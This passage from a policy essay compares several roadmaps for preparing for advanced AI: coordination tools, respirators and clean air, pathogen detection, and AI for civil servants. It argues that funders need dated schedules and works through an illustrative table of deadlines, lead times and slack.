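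Forethought promotes tools for reaching agreements more strongly than the other roadmaps do, but it also warns that a small clique could use them to take power and that people might bind themselves permanently to choices they are not yet wise enough to make. IFP included no negotiation tools in its 2025 collection. It asks for them in its 2026 call, but emphasizes helping scattered people with a common interest form coalitions.

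That emphasis partly answers the worry about cliques. Among five conspirators, only ten pairs need to trust each other, which they can manage in person. A group of 5,000 has about 12.5 million pairs, so easier coordination should help the large group far more. But this holds only if both groups can use the same tools. A company or government that kept the best negotiator for its own leaders would reverse the effect, so wide access has to be part of the project from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want rules against seizing power to be agreed early, while nobody knows who stands to gain and nearly everybody therefore supports them.

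The lists differ on respirators and software mainly because their authors chose projects differently. Forethought considers only AI applications, which excludes masks. None of IFP's seven security proposals from 2025 is about masks or clean air, although the foreword recommends far-UVC and a build-up of protective equipment. Snyder-Beattie looked for measures that work against any pathogen and put masks first. The newer programmes have moved towards that view. In its 2026 call, IFP asks for far-UVC, better filters and glycol vapour, and says that a company making better protective equipment would qualify. Zaremba's list includes protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. The British lab is starting with detection and medicines.

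A list of AI tools leaves out most of the physical work, which is the part that can't be put off until AI improves. Physical work is also expensive. The United States has about 50 million essential workers, and if the OpenAI Foundation spent the whole $130 million on respirators, it would get 7.8 million at Snyder-Beattie's target price, or 2.6 million at $50 each.

### Lists or schedules?

A critic could say that these documents set out what a funder should build but not when it has to be ready. This is true of Forethought's list, which advises choosing methods to suit the "target timeline" but doesn't give a timeline for any tool.

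IFP's single date shows why this matters, because one date for the whole collection can't distinguish projects that would be late from projects that would be early. The Great Refactor would meet IFP's condition if it finished at the end of 2029, but the deadline for securing software passed in September 2026, so it would be 39 months late. A pathogen-detection network finished on the same day might be early, if AI can't help anyone design a new pathogen until the 2030s.

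IFP might reply that nobody could have supplied better dates in 2025. Its foreword stresses how badly people forecast technology, describes the collection as incomplete, and expresses hope for a series of small, correct decisions instead of a master plan. A list, unlike a schedule, is also meant to attract people to start projects, and a false deadline might put them off. Most forecasters in 2025 did expect dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they did, so a schedule written then would probably have been wrong.

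But a funder can correct a wrong date when new evidence arrives only if someone wrote the date down. Funders' choices also already imply dates. A funder that spends $125 million on datasets this year and leaves air filters until later is assuming something about when people will need the filters.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid part of the problem by tying work to events. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of the fastest progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. "Before AI automates AI research" stays useful as a deadline even if the forecast moves by two years. But a government still needs a rough date to decide when to begin. Snyder-Beattie's plan comes closest to a schedule, with quantities, prices and a delivery date for the masks. It is also the easiest to criticise, because anyone can check whether factories are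 delivering two million masks a month.

### Three entries with dates

Each row below takes an item from one of the roadmaps and counts months from December 2026. Every figure is an assumption.

| Project | Deadline | Lead time | Slack | Slack for a quicker first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing small hospitals (from the OpenAI Foundation's list) | 3 | 2 + 9 = 11 | −8 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| National pathogen-detection network (from IFP's) | 24 | 12/10 + 30 = 31.2 | −7.2 | 24 − 13.2 = +10.8 |
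| Advanced AI for civil servants (from MacAskill and Moorhouse's) | 12 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | −6 | 12 − 12 = 0 |

The deadline for the hospitals is based on the assumption that criminals will be able to download an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra in March 2027. The lead time allows two months to enrol hospitals and train their staff, and nine months for repairs. The quicker version is based on the assumption that hospitals can take their most exposed machines off the internet in two months. A funder who accepts these figures should pay for the quicker version first, even though the repairs would do more good in the long run.

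The deadline for the detection network is based on an assumed 10% chance that AI will let a well-resourced group design a new pathogen within two years, but nobody knows the real probability. The lead time is 31.2 months, assuming that AI does 12 months of thinking work ten times as fast and that signing agreements with cities, equipping sites and training staff takes another 30 months. Even unlimited free computing would save only 1.2 months. Covering just the largest cities and airports would take 12 months of physical work, which cuts the lead time to 13.2 months. If the deadline is 12 months away, the smaller network would be about five weeks late and the full one 19 months late.

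For the civil servants, the deadline is MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger point, assumed to be a year away. Changing the purchasing and privacy rules, buying and securing a system, and training staff are assumed to take six months each, or 18 months in total. If staff train while the rules change, by practising on ordinary models with public information, the total falls to 12 months. That leaves no slack, so one delayed contract would make the project late.

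Some of these guesses would be cheap to improve. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant to examine how AI's test scores relate to what people can do in a real laboratory, which bears directly on the 24-month figure. The 30 months of physical work may be even easier to check, because a funder could ask ten cities how long they would take to sign an agreement and allow sewage sampling.
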